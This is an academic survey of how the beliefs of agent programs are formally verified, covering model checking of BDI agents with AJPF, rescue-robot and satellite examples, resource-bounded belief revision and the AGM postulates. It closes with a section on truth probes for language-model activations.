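The properties also contain temporal operators. Here □φ means that φ is true from now on, and ◇φ means that φ is true now or at some later moment. (Jago used the same symbols for single steps of inference.) For the agent that looks after a computer, a designer might want to check this property:

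□(B off → ◇I working)

Whenever the agent believes that the power is off, it will sooner or later intend to have a working computer. The check has three steps:

1. A translator turns the program into a Promela model, in which the belief base is ordinary data that Spin can inspect.
2. Spin negates the property and builds an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the runs that violate it. These are the runs in which the agent at some moment believes that the power is off and never afterwards intends to have a working computer.
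3. Spin searches for a run that the program can perform and the automaton accepts. If there is one, Spin reports it as a counterexample. If there is none, the property is true of every run of the model.

Bordini and colleagues used the method to verify properties of a simulated auction. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, they added a translation into Java for Java PathFinder, a model checker that runs the Java program itself.

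Each new agent language would have needed its own translation. Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, in *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages*, therefore designed a shared layer on which interpreters for many BDI languages could run. The system that grew out of it, Agent Java PathFinder or AJPF, was the first comprehensive approach to verifying BDI programs, according to *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011). It executes the agent's program on a modified Java virtual machine, which returns to every point where the run could have gone differently and tries the alternatives. Its property language has five operators besides the temporal and logical ones:

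| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs by the reasoning built into its programming language |
| G f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f | f is one of the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A f | The last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent performed it |
| P(f) | f is true in the environment, which may be a simulation |

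For a language with no inference, B f again means that f is in the belief base. Several languages add a small reasoning engine, and for these AJPF treats the agent's beliefs as closed under the engine's rules. This meets Alechina and Logan's condition that closure should use only the agent's internal logic. Their condition about time is assumed, because the model treats the engine's answers as taking no time. The sentence f must be simple, so a designer cannot write BBp or B¬p.

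### Belief bases and possible worlds

MCMAS, another model checker, has an operator for knowledge. It uses interpreted systems, in which an agent knows whatever is true in every global state that it cannot distinguish from the current one. Alechina and Logan observe that knowledge in this sense is hard to relate to the beliefs of an implemented BDI agent. They argue that anyone verifying a real agent program will inevitably determine the agent's beliefs from its data, because its code contains no accessibility relation. They say that Bordini and colleagues did this too, despite officially adopting a possible-worlds theory.

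An AgentSpeak program checks whether a plan applies by querying its belief base. Which plan runs therefore depends on what is in the base, and a sentence that is true in every indistinguishable state but missing from the base has no effect on the choice.

"Inevitable" is too strong if it covers every question about a real program, because an interpreted system needs only local states, which every program has. The developers of AJPF have experimented with generating models from agent programs and exporting them to other checkers, including MCMAS. A designer could use such a model to find out what can be learned from an agent's state, for instance whether a robot's choice of route reveals the location of a secret depot.

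Possible worlds are also useful when an agent has to reason about what it doesn't know. Vezina and Esfandiari (2022), in *Epistemic Reasoning in Jason*, discuss a robot that has a map of a five-by-five grid but does not know where on the grid it is. (Jason is a widely used version of AgentSpeak.) The robot can see only the neighbouring cells, and there is an obstacle directly below it. What it sees fits two cells on the map. The shortest route to its destination starts to the left from one of these cells and to the right from the other. The robot's belief base contains what it has seen but does not list the two possible locations.

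Vezina and Esfandiari's extension gives the agent a set of worlds, one for each cell it might be in. When the agent acquires a belief, the extension deletes the worlds where that belief is false. If the agent later drops a belief, the extension starts again from the original set. The agent knows p if p is true in every remaining world, and considers p possible if p is true in at least one:

possible p = ¬K¬p

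The robot can then have a plan for moving in some possible direction when it does not know the right one. It will not waste time going up or down.

This kind of knowledge still depends on the belief base. If the camera reports an obstacle that isn't there, the extension may delete the world that matches the robot's true position, and the robot will then "know" that it is somewhere else.

### The rescue robot

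In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues give the fullest example of verifying an agent's beliefs instead of facts. Rather than proving □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, they propose proving □B¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. Similarly, they propose replacing ◇good with ◇B good. The proof then concerns only the decision-making program, so the designer can leave the physical world out of the model.

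In their example, an earthquake has buried somebody under rubble in one square of a nine-square grid. A robot searches the squares one by one, and its sensor reports any human in the same square. If it detects nobody, it records that the square is empty and moves to one it hasn't checked. Its goal is to leave, and it may do so when it believes that it has found the human or that the whole area is empty.

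AJPF needs some source of sensor reports, since otherwise the robot could never come to believe that it sees anyone. Dennis and colleagues do not simulate a building. Whenever the robot consults its sensor, the model offers both answers, "human" and "no human", and AJPF explores what happens after each. They verified two properties of the searcher, s, in this way:

- □(Bₛ can-leave → (Bₛ found ∨ Bₛ area-empty)). If the searcher believes that it can leave, it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty.
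- (□¬Bₛ human) → ◇Bₛ at(0,0) ∧ … ∧ ◇Bₛ at(2,2). If the searcher never believes that it sees the human, then for each of the nine squares, it will at some time believe that it is there.

The second property is easier to satisfy than it looks. The program adds the belief that the robot is in the next square just before it sends the motors the command to move there, so even a robot with no wheels would come to believe, in turn, that it was in each of the nine squares.

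A second robot lifts the rubble. When the searcher finds the human, it sends their position to the lifter, which adopts the goal of freeing them. Dennis and colleagues consider two versions of the lifter. One treats having moved some rubble as enough to conclude that the human is free. They can prove that if this version receives the message, it will eventually believe that the human is free.

The other version goes on lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. They cannot prove the same of this lifter, because nothing guarantees that its sensors will ever report this. What they verified instead runs from a belief to an intention:

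Bₗ human(X,Y) → ◇(Iₗ free(human) ∨ Bₗ free(human))

If the lifter believes that the human is at a certain position, it will eventually intend to free them, unless it comes to believe they are already free. This formula would still be true if the lifter did nothing but shift rubble from then on.

Most people trapped under rubble would prefer the second robot, although the theorem about the first is more impressive. The first robot is certain to believe that it has succeeded because it needs so little evidence. A designer who looked only for guarantees of the form ◇B good would have a reason to choose the worse program.

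The formulas for avoiding harm have a similar weakness. Dennis and colleagues explain □B¬bad as meaning that the agent never believes something bad is happening, but that is the weaker property □¬B bad. A robot with a cap over its lens satisfies this weaker property because it never believes anything about what is in front of it. AJPF does not allow B¬bad, so a designer who wants the stronger property has to use a positive belief such as "it is safe". In another of their examples, a car may accelerate only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front, so it would not accelerate with a cap over its sensor.

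### Adding assumptions about the world

To prove that the searcher really finds the human, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions to the property about the nine squares:

| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| Correct sensors | At every moment, the robot believes that it sees the human if and only if they are in the same square |
| Correct movement | At every moment, the robot believes that it is in a square if and only if it is in that square |
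| Stationary human | There is a square in which the human stays for ever |

They define finding the human as being in the same square and believing that it sees them. The proof considers two cases:

1. Suppose the robot at some time believes that it sees the human. Because its sensors are correct, the human is in the same square, so the robot has found them.
2. Suppose it never believes this. By the verified property, it will at some time believe that it is in the human's square. Because its movement is correct, it is there at that time. The human has not moved, so they are in the same square, and because its sensors are correct, the robot believes that it sees them. This contradicts the supposition, so the second case never arises.

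An automatic prover confirmed the result for the nine-square grid. Only the verified property comes from examining the program, and the rest follows from the assumptions by ordinary deduction. The conclusion does not follow if the human may crawl between squares, because the robot could keep missing them.

Case 1 requires the first half of the "if and only if" in the sensor assumption, that the robot never mistakes a coat for a person. Case 2 requires the second half, that it never overlooks a person. Together with the program, the first half also makes the robot's belief count as knowledge in the sense of MCMAS, because it excludes the runs in which the robot wrongly believes it sees the human.

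Taken literally, the movement assumption is false even for a perfect robot, because the program records the new square before the wheels start to turn. A weaker assumption would be enough, for example that the robot always arrives in a square before it reads its sensor there. Because the assumption is written as a formula, anyone can compare it with the program and notice the problem. Dennis and colleagues give this as a main reason for their approach. If the designer had built a detailed simulation of the building and checked the robot inside it, the same assumptions would be somewhere in the simulation's code, and people relying on the proof might never find them.

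The proofs about the two robots can be combined in the same way. Once the searcher has found the human, it will send a message, and once the first version of the lifter has received a message, it will come to believe that the human is free. So if every message arrives, whenever the searcher believes that it has found the human, the lifter will eventually believe that the human is free. Checking each robot separately takes much less computation than checking the pair, because the model checker doesn't have to check every combination of their states.

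Dennis and colleagues also assume that if the careful lifter intends to free the human, it will eventually believe that the rubble is clear. Even then, they can conclude only that the lifter will believe the human is free. To conclude that the human is free, one has to assume that this belief is true.

### What the program answers for

One objection to proofs of this kind is that they leave out the mistakes that matter most. Suppose the searcher reaches the human's square but its sensor fails to detect the human. The searcher records that the square is empty, checks the others, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. Both of its verified properties hold in this run. If the sensor instead mistakes a coat for a person, the lifter forms an intention to free the coat, as the lifter's verified property requires.

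The assumption of correct sensors is also very strong, because it covers every moment of the run. If each reading independently has a 98% chance of being right, and the human is in the last of nine squares, the probability that all nine readings are right is 0.98⁹, or about 83%.

Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its external effects. They reply that no proof can cover everything in the physical world, and that the decisions are worth verifying separately. In many systems the program replaces a human pilot or operator, and people want to know whether it will make the same decisions as that person, given the same information. If a pilot with a faulty altimeter flies too low, an investigator will distinguish the instrument's fault from the pilot's. A proof that the program never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe lets people make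 the same distinction in advance.

Dennis and colleagues' method also partly addresses misperception. Because the model checker tries every combination of reports, it tests how the program responds to false and even contradictory ones. They applied the method to software for satellites flying in formation, which they had already tested in simulation and on physical hardware. The model checker found cases that those tests had missed. For example, a satellite might receive a report of a newly broken thruster after it had aborted its manoeuvre, or a report that a thruster it had repaired was broken again. The researchers added plans to deal with these cases.

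Dennis and colleagues' proof about a car's decisions can be combined with a proof about physics. Other researchers had already proved that cars never collide if they keep a certain distance, which depends on their speeds, their brakes and the reaction time of the driver or program. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes it is safe to do so, even though it also pursues goals such as reaching the speed limit. The belief "safe" connects the two proofs, on the assumption that the system calculates it correctly.

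An error in that calculation could be fatal without affecting the agent's proof. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, both brake at 5 m/s², and the one behind can accelerate at 2 m/s² and takes a second to react. If the front car brakes, it stops after 90 metres. In the worst case, the rear car speeds up for a second, covering 31 metres, and then needs another 102.4 metres to stop, so it must stay at least 43.4 metres behind. If a programmer forgot the 30 metres that the rear car covers at its original speed before it reacts, the program would accept a gap of 13.4 metres, but the proof would still hold because the car would accelerate only when it believed that it was safe.

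The reply works best when the instruments can be clearly separated from the decisions. In the rescue robot, part of the problem lies in the program. The sensor may miss someone 2% of the time, but the program treated one negative reading as conclusive. If the robot visited each square twice, and the errors were independent, it would overlook the human only once in 2,500 searches. A human searcher who knew that the detector was imperfect might well go back. The verified properties take the robot's beliefs as given, so they cannot show that it believed something too readily.

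Dennis and colleagues wanted to include sensor reliability in later work. In their example, the sensors and the actions are each 98% reliable, and the theorem gives a 97% chance that the agent will never believe it is in a bad state. Such a theorem would give a probability instead of certainty, but it would still be about what the agent believes.

### Time, memory and messages

A property such as ◇B found has no deadline. It is true even of a robot that takes a month to draw the conclusion, which is too late to help someone under rubble. Proving that an agent will reach a conclusion in time requires a model that counts the agent's inferences. Alechina and Logan report using model checking on systems in which every rule that an agent fires is a separate transition. Abdur Rakib studied in *Verifying requirements for resource-bounded agents* (2011) how much time, memory and communication such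 agents need to achieve a goal.

A small example shows how these requirements affect one another. Eight sensors each report that a different room is clear. Three rules let agents infer that a corridor is clear if its two rooms are, that a floor is clear if its two corridors are, and that the building is clear if its two floors are. Concluding that the building is clear takes seven inferences: four about corridors, two about floors and one about the building. In each cycle, an agent can fire one rule or send one belief to another agent. Its memory has space for its own sensors' reports and a limited number of other slots for conclusions and beliefs it receives. A new conclusion can overwrite an old one.

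| Number of agents | Reports held by each | Fewest cycles | Messages | Slots needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Two agents can each deal with one floor in three cycles. One then sends its conclusion to the other, which draws the final conclusion in the fifth cycle. Using four agents takes two more messages and saves no time. A single agent needs three slots, because it has to remember that the first floor is clear while it holds beliefs about both corridors of the second. With two slots, it would never reach the conclusion.

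A designer can find such limits by using a model checker to test the claim that the agents cannot reach the conclusion within a given number of cycles. With two agents, the claim is true for four cycles but false for five, and the counterexample is a schedule the agents could follow to reach the conclusion.

The number of states grows quickly because the agents can draw their conclusions in many different orders. For one agent with unlimited memory, the eight-room building allows 26 sets of conclusions. Adding a level to make sixteen rooms raises this to 677, and adding another to make thirty-two rooms raises it to 458,330. Rakib's experiments and analysis suggested that a standard model checker was unlikely to handle problems of a reasonable size unless the designer reduced this branching.

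One of his solutions is to specify the agents' reasoning strategy. If an agent always deals with rooms in a fixed order, the three buildings allow only 8, 16 and 32 sets of conclusions. The proof then applies only to agents that follow this order. The other solution is to replace some agents with a short description of their external behaviour, for example that an agent will answer any question within five cycles. Rakib combined the two in a tool called TVRBA, which prepares the input for the Maude model checker.

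The designer can also limit how many levels of belief about belief an agent explores. *Exploring the Future with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Fisher and Ghidini, 2008) describes agents that run directly from a logical specification and can reason about one another's beliefs. The specification can include this limit. A low limit prevents an agent from spending all its time working out what one agent believes that another believes.

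### Verification in 2025 and 2026

AJPF is still in use. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses it to check a BDI agent on a ground robot against formal safety requirements. The agent is responsible for the robot's safety function, so the proof covers a small program with a limited job. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends AJPF because it checks the same code the robot will run. The checking is done beforehand, so it does not slow the robot down.

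The example property in that paper is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached the goal location. The paper also suggests translating such properties into ordinary language, so that people with no training in logic can compare them with what they wanted. A careful translation would have to keep the word "believe", because someone who read that the robot "will eventually reach the goal location" would think the proof covered its wheels and sensors.

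Checking every combination of perceptions is expensive. These are some of Dennis and colleagues' results for their satellites, on a dual-core laptop:

| Agent | What could vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults | Whether it has a plan and has reached its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite, possible faults | The same, and the condition of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
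| The leader of four satellites | Which of them report being in position, during a change of formation | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

Faster computers help only a little, because each additional yes-or-no perception doubles the number of combinations. With ten perceptions, there are 1,024 combinations every time the agent acts, and over a billion possible sequences after three actions. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) raises the same problem with model checking in general, and adds that each model checker is usually limited to particular kinds of property. It considers using proof assistants instead, which are programs that check every step of a proof a person writes with them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one approach to agents containing a language model treats the model as a source of arbitrary outputs, much as AJPF treats the rescue robot's sensor.

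Other researchers test agents in simulation without trying to prove that a property holds in every run. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) takes this approach and notes that an agent's beliefs may be partial or wrong. In a simulated building, a tester can compare where the robot believes a person is with where the simulated person actually is. AJPF can in principle express the same comparison, because B f ∧ ¬P(f) means that the agent believes f but f is false in its simulated environment. The tester will discover that the robot overlooks people in dark corners only if the simulation includes dark corners and a sensor that works badly in them.

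## Checking an agent against a standard of rational belief

A tester can find some mistakes in the rescue robot's beliefs without knowing where the person under the rubble is. If the robot believes both that a square is empty and that it is not, one of those beliefs is false wherever the person is. Consistency is therefore a natural norm for an agent's beliefs. A designer can check whether an agent meets this norm if they can ascribe beliefs to it without assuming that it is rational.

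### Looking for contradictions

In KD45, principle D makes Bp ∧ B¬p false at every world of every model. A designer can write the formula, but no agent that the logic describes could make it true, so a check for contradictory beliefs would find none in any program. If the designer instead reads the agent's beliefs from its memory, the formula can be true, as it is of the robot whose two temperature sensors disagree. The designer can then check this property for each p that the agent can have beliefs about:

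□¬(Bp ∧ B¬p)

If the property fails, the counterexample shows the designer which readings or messages caused the contradiction. (In AJPF, the designer would need a separate word for the negation, such as "occupied" for "not empty".)

This norm may be too strict for an agent whose sensors can disagree at any moment. A more reasonable one is that the agent removes any contradiction before it acts. If "ready" is true whenever the agent has finished thinking and is about to act, the property is:

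□(ready → ¬(Bp ∧ B¬p))

Both checks look only for a sentence stored alongside its negation. Suppose an agent has the rules "if it is a weekday, the museum is open" and "if it is not a weekday, the museum is open", and someone tells it that the museum is not open. These beliefs are inconsistent in classical logic, because today either is a weekday or is not. But if the agent doesn't know whether it is a weekday, and applies a rule only when it believes the rule's condition, it will never conclude that the museum is open. It passes both checks, although it violates the stronger norm of classical consistency.

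### The AGM postulates

An agent that finds a contradiction has to give up a belief. The best-known theory of how a rational agent would do this is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents the agent's beliefs as a set K that contains all its own classical consequences. If Cn(K) is the set of everything that follows from K, then K = Cn(K). The theory has three operations:

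- Expansion, K + A, adds A and everything that then follows.
- Contraction, K ÷ A, gives up A.
- Revision, K * A, adds A and gives up whatever conflicts with it.

Any rational contraction should satisfy six basic postulates:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ A = Cn(K ÷ A) | The agent still believes everything that follows from its beliefs |
| Inclusion | K ÷ A ⊆ K | It gains no new beliefs |
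| Vacuity | If A ∉ K, then K ÷ A = K | If it did not believe A, nothing changes |
| Success | If A is not a logical truth, then A ∉ K ÷ A | It no longer believes A |
| Recovery | If A ∈ K, then K ⊆ (K ÷ A) + A | If it adds A again, it regains every belief it lost |
| Equivalence | If Cn(A) = Cn(B), then K ÷ A = K ÷ B | Giving up either of two equivalent sentences has the same result |

The postulates leave some choices open. An agent that wants to stop believing that the screen is dark can give up either the belief that the power is off or the belief that the screen is dark if the power is off.

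No program can store K, which is infinite. Programs can store a finite belief base instead, but revising one under classical logic is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Wassermann (1998), in *Resource Bounded Belief Revision*, describes the AGM agent as a perfect reasoner with infinite memory. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, objected that theories of this kind impose "unnecessarily strong standards" and proposed an economic standard, under which an agent uses its preferences to choose among possible revisions.

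### Giving up a belief in polynomial time

Alechina, Jago and Logan, in *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, designed a fast contraction algorithm for rule-based agents. The agent's memory contains literals, and it never revises its rules. Whenever it fires a rule, it records a justification, which consists of the conclusion and the premises it used. A belief that the agent started with, observed or heard from another agent has a justification with no premises. To give up A, the agent does the following:

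1. It deletes every justification that has A as a premise.
2. It goes through the justifications for A. If one has no premises, the agent deletes it. Otherwise it applies this whole procedure to the weakest premise, the one it least prefers to keep.
3. It deletes A.

*Preference-Based Belief Revision for Rule-Based Agents* (Alechina, Jago and Logan, 2012) gives the example of an agent that knows about wine. One of its rules is that if x is in region y, and y is part of z, then x is in z. The other is that nothing in France is in Australia. The agent starts with beliefs 1 to 4 below and derives 5 to 7. Another agent then tells it, wrongly, that Château Lafite is in Tasmania, and the first agent derives 9.

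| | Belief | Premises | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Château Lafite is in Pauillac | None | 1 |
| 2 | Pauillac is part of Bordeaux | None | 2 |
| 3 | Bordeaux is part of France | None | 3 |
| 4 | Tasmania is part of Australia | None | 4 |
| 5 | Château Lafite is in Bordeaux | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Château Lafite is in France | 5, 3 | 1 |
| 7 | Château Lafite is not in Australia | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | Château Lafite is in Tasmania | None | 0 |
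| 9 | Château Lafite is in Australia | 8, 4 | 0 |

The agent prefers its initial beliefs to what others tell it. The numbers for beliefs without premises are only illustrative, but the rest follow from them, because a justification is as good as its weakest premise and a belief is as good as its best justification.

Beliefs 7 and 9 contradict each other, and 9 has the lower preference, so the agent gives up 9. No justification has 9 as a premise, so step 1 changes nothing. In step 2, the agent finds that 9 rests on 8 and 4. Belief 8 is the weaker of the two, so the agent applies the procedure to 8. The procedure deletes the justification for 9, then the justification for 8, then 8 itself. Finally, the agent deletes 9. It is left with beliefs 1 to 7, which are consistent.

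If the agent trusted its informant enough to give belief 8 a preference of 5, belief 9 would have a preference of 4 and the agent would give up belief 7 instead. The procedure would work back from 7 through 6 and 5 to 1 and delete all four beliefs, and the agent would then believe that Château Lafite is in Tasmania.

The algorithm never removes a belief that the agent prefers to A, but it may remove more beliefs than necessary. Suppose A follows from B and C together, and also from B and D. Giving up B would be enough, but if the agent prefers B to the other two, it gives up both C and D. Finding the smallest set of beliefs to remove can take exponential time.

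The algorithm runs in O(kr + n) time, where n is the number of beliefs, r the number of rules and k the largest number of premises in a rule. This is because it deletes each justification at most once, along with the references to it from its premises and conclusion. A rule with variables, like the one about regions, counts once for each way of filling them in. With 500 beliefs and 1,000 rules of up to three premises, the algorithm needs at most about 5,000 steps. Working out the preferences adds O(n log n + kr).

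### The postulate that fails

Alechina and colleagues prove that the algorithm satisfies every basic AGM postulate for contraction except recovery. Suppose an agent has the rule "if the power is off, the screen is dark". It believes that the power is off and has inferred that the screen is dark. Its camera, which it trusts more, then shows a lit screen, so the agent gives up the belief that the screen is dark and, with it, the belief that the power is off. Later it learns that the camera was pointing at the wrong screen and that the right one is dark. It believes again that the screen is dark. Recovery would require it to regain the belief that the power is off as well, but it does not.

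A classical agent that satisfied recovery would regain the belief that the power is off. While it held that belief, it also believed "if the screen is dark, the power is off", because a classical conditional is true whenever its "then" part is true. Recovery requires the agent to keep this conditional when it gives up the belief that the screen is dark. If it then learned that the screen is dark after all, it would infer that the power is off.

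This inference is poor because the agent had no evidence for the conditional apart from its belief that the power was off. The screen might be dark because it is in sleep mode. Violating recovery is therefore not a fault in general, and Alechina and colleagues note that recovery is the most controversial of the postulates and that many other definitions of contraction violate it too. The violation is a problem when the agent gave up the belief by mistake, as here, since the agent may have lost a true belief about the power. They suggest that the agent could save a copy of its memory before each contraction and restore it if the next operation adds the same belief back. This would not help if the agent learned anything else in between.

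Dropping recovery also leaves a gap in the standard, because the other five postulates allow an agent to erase its whole memory, except for its rules, whenever it gives up a belief. The 2012 version fills the gap with two further postulates. The agent must keep all its rules, and when it gives up A, it may remove another belief only if A depended on that belief through a chain of weakest premises. Alechina and colleagues prove that a contraction satisfies these two postulates and the other five exactly when their method could produce it.

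The closure postulate is also much weaker here than in AGM, because Cn now refers to the agent's own rules rather than classical logic. Alechina and colleagues show that even an agent that stops before firing all its rules has closed beliefs, if we count only the rules it has fired. Such an agent cannot violate closure, so the postulate no longer tests its reasoning.

### Accepting a new belief

In classical logic, an agent can revise its beliefs by giving up ¬A and then adding A:

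K * A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A

This doesn't work for the wine agent. It has no belief that Château Lafite is not in Tasmania, because inferring this from beliefs 4 and 7 requires modus tollens, which the agent lacks. It therefore has nothing to give up, and adding belief 8 still leads to a contradiction about Australia. Alechina and colleagues instead have the agent add the new belief, fire all its rules, and then give up the less preferred belief in each contradictory pair until no such pairs are left.

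This method satisfies all of the six basic AGM postulates for revision except A ∈ K * A, which requires the agent to believe A after revising by it. The wine agent rightly violates this postulate when it rejects the report about Tasmania. A designer who wants the postulate anyway can make the agent prefer newer beliefs to older ones, as long as no single belief leads to a contradiction by the agent's rules.

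### Belief revision in Jason

Alechina, Bordini and colleagues, in *Automating Belief Revision for AgentSpeak*, proposed adding the algorithm to Jason. Its interpreter did not check whether new beliefs contradicted old ones, and consistency was "the responsibility of the programmer". Contradictions could come from sensors, messages, or plans that add beliefs.

Jason already let programmers replace its belief revision function, a method called brf. For future releases, Alechina and colleagues planned a version that used the algorithm. The only change the interpreter needed was to label each belief that a plan adds with the plan's name. The new method could then look up the plan's context, and its trigger if that was a belief, and record them as the new belief's premises. By default the agent would prefer what it perceived to what others told it, and newer information to older.

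One example is an agent that buys shares. Another agent tells it that a company's sales are up. The buying agent trusts the sender and believes that the company is well managed, so one of its plans adds the belief that the shares are a good buy. A news service, whose reports count as perceptions, then reports that a rival's shares have risen by ten points. Another plan concludes that the first company's shares are not a good buy. The algorithm keeps the second conclusion and removes the first, which depends on a message.

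When the algorithm removes a belief, it must also discard that belief's weakest premise. If that premise is the message about sales, the agent will stop believing that the company's sales are up, although sales can be up when the shares are a bad buy. The programmer presumably meant the plan as a rule of thumb, but the algorithm applies it as a rule without exceptions and cannot revise it.

The programmer also has to choose between two styles of belief revision. The coherence style, which follows AGM, lets the agent keep a belief that has lost its only justification, as long as it is consistent with the agent's other beliefs. The reason-maintenance style makes the agent give up such a belief. If the agent believes that the shares are a good buy only because it believes that the company is well managed, and then stops believing that the company is well managed, only reason maintenance makes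 it give up its belief about the shares. Alechina and colleagues think that reason maintenance is clearly better for the share buyer, but that coherence may suit other applications.

Neither style revises intentions. If the agent already intends to buy the shares, it may keep that intention unless the programmer writes a plan for dropping it. A designer can look for this mistake by checking □(I buy → B good-buy), which requires the agent to believe the shares are a good buy whenever it intends to buy them.

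### Standards that no bounded agent can meet

The algorithm removes contradictory pairs, but it would not notice the inconsistency about the museum, and with any known method, finding every such inconsistency in a large set of beliefs can take impossibly long. Some philosophers conclude that classical consistency is not a standard for bounded agents at all:

1. An agent ought to do something only if it can.
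2. A bounded agent with many beliefs cannot ensure that they are all consistent.
3. It is therefore not true that it ought to ensure this.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the first premise with a moral example. Abe is trapped under a ten-ton truck. Beth cannot lift it, so she has no duty to do so, though perhaps she ought to phone for help. In 1982, Paul Thagard applied the same idea to reasoning, holding that epistemic principles should not require more than people are psychologically able to do.

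Richard Feldman and Earl Conee denied that the premise holds for belief. In the encyclopedia's more detailed version of one of their examples, a mother, Belinda, has evidence that shows her son is guilty of a crime, but she is psychologically unable to assess it. Her evidence still seems to justify believing that he is guilty. Feldman and Conee also pointed out that a teacher may set a standard for an A that most students cannot reach. But some students can reach it, and a teacher who gave an A only for proving that 0 = 1 would be unreasonable. Similarly, a stranger could assess the evidence against Belinda's son. These examples suggest that a standard can exceed one agent's abilities, but not that it can exceed the abilities of every bounded agent.

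Defenders of ideal standards can reply that an ideal may still be used to rank agents that fall short of it. A designer can prefer the program with fewer inconsistencies without claiming that either program ought to have none. This reply doesn't depend on whether "ought" implies "can", but it does require a way to measure how far each agent falls short. Counting contradictions is not enough, because a robot with one contradiction about whether a child is in its path is worse than a robot with ten about the colour of the walls. A measure based only on consistency would also rank a robot with no beliefs highest.

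Another response is to lower the standard. Christopher Cherniak proposed that a minimally rational agent would sometimes eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise in its beliefs. Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that conditions like this are too permissive. The encyclopedia gives the example of an agent that satisfies Cherniak's condition by removing a few inconsistencies only on Tuesdays.

In *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Solaki holds that agents should know the consequences they can feasibly reach. Her example is Alice, who sees two cards and knows that any card with an even number on one side is red on the other. The first card shows an 8 and the second shows brown. Alice can infer by modus ponens that the first card is red on the back, and by modus tollens that the second has an odd number. Under time pressure, she may manage only the first inference, which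 is easier. By Solaki's standard, she would be at fault if she missed the first conclusion, but not if she missed the second.

Solaki rules out explicit contradictions, which she thinks any logically competent agent would avoid. Work by Alechina and colleagues supports her in the case of rule-based agents, which can find and remove contradictory pairs of beliefs in polynomial time. Someone who accepts that "ought" implies "can" may therefore excuse an agent for missing an inconsistency hidden among thousands of rules, but not usually for acting while it believes that Château Lafite both is and is not in Australia.

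## Describing the beliefs of language models

Alechina and Logan's method requires a translation from an agent's internal states to beliefs. The wine agent has a belief base. The wheeled robot has none, but its designer can decide what the values in its memory mean. A language model also has no belief base. It is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Its developers trained it by adjusting billions of numbers until its estimates fitted a vast collection of text, and nobody chose what its internal states would mean. Researchers who want to apply the method to a language model therefore have to find a translation by experiment.

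### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. It recomputes these numbers in a series of layers, drawing on earlier tokens, and predicts the next token from the final result. Researchers can inspect the numbers at each stage, called activations, as easily as a robot's memory, but a single activation rarely corresponds to anything people have a name for.

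A probe is a small, separate program that classifies activations. To build one for belief, researchers do the following:

1. They collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. They give each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer, often those of the last token. Call this list of numbers h.
3. They train a classifier on the recorded activations. A common choice is logistic regression, which looks for weights w and a constant b that bring the score 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.
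4. They fix w and b and test the probe on new statements, preferably about other subjects.

The probe never receives the text itself, so it can succeed only if the activations contain something that separates true statements from false ones.

*Social Priors* (2026) gives a recent example. Its probe used activations from layer 49 of the model Qwen3-32B and was trained on four sets of 354 statements: facts about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. The researchers tested the probe on 200 new statements in each of 15 models. The AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one) ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. Individual verdicts were less reliable than one would expect from the AUC. When the threshold was set so that only 1% of false statements passed as true, the probe typically recognised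 only half of the true ones.

The negations in the training data matter. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (large language models), describe how probes from 2023 failed without them. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose one component of the activations tracks whether a statement is true, and another tracks whether it would be true without the word "not":

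| Statement | True? | True without "not"? | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on statements like the first two can classify such statements without error by adding the components. On negated statements the sum is always zero, so the probe can only guess. *Social Priors* uses statements and their negations to separate a general truth direction from the part that depends on negation.

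### Learned and stipulated translations

After training, a probe translates a model's internal states into beliefs by a fixed rule, much like the rule for the robot's temperature sensor. But it gives a result only for a statement that the model has just processed, and doesn't list everything the model believes. Using a probe is therefore like asking one of Kaplan and Schubert's belief machines a question. The result does not show whether the model represented the statement in any way beforehand.

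The labels are a more serious problem, because researchers want to know what the model believes but train the probe on what is true. Suppose the training set has 1,000 statements and the model has false beliefs about 50 of them. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would differ from the labels on those 50 statements. Another probe might match every label by tracking some other feature, such as whether a well-informed writer would make the statement, and training would select that probe instead.

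*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) accepts that probes likely capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted human beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, especially on plausible falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. Its probe separated ordinary true and false statements well, with an AUC of 0.92 in one model and 0.99 in another, but this does not establish what the probe measures on those plausible falsehoods.

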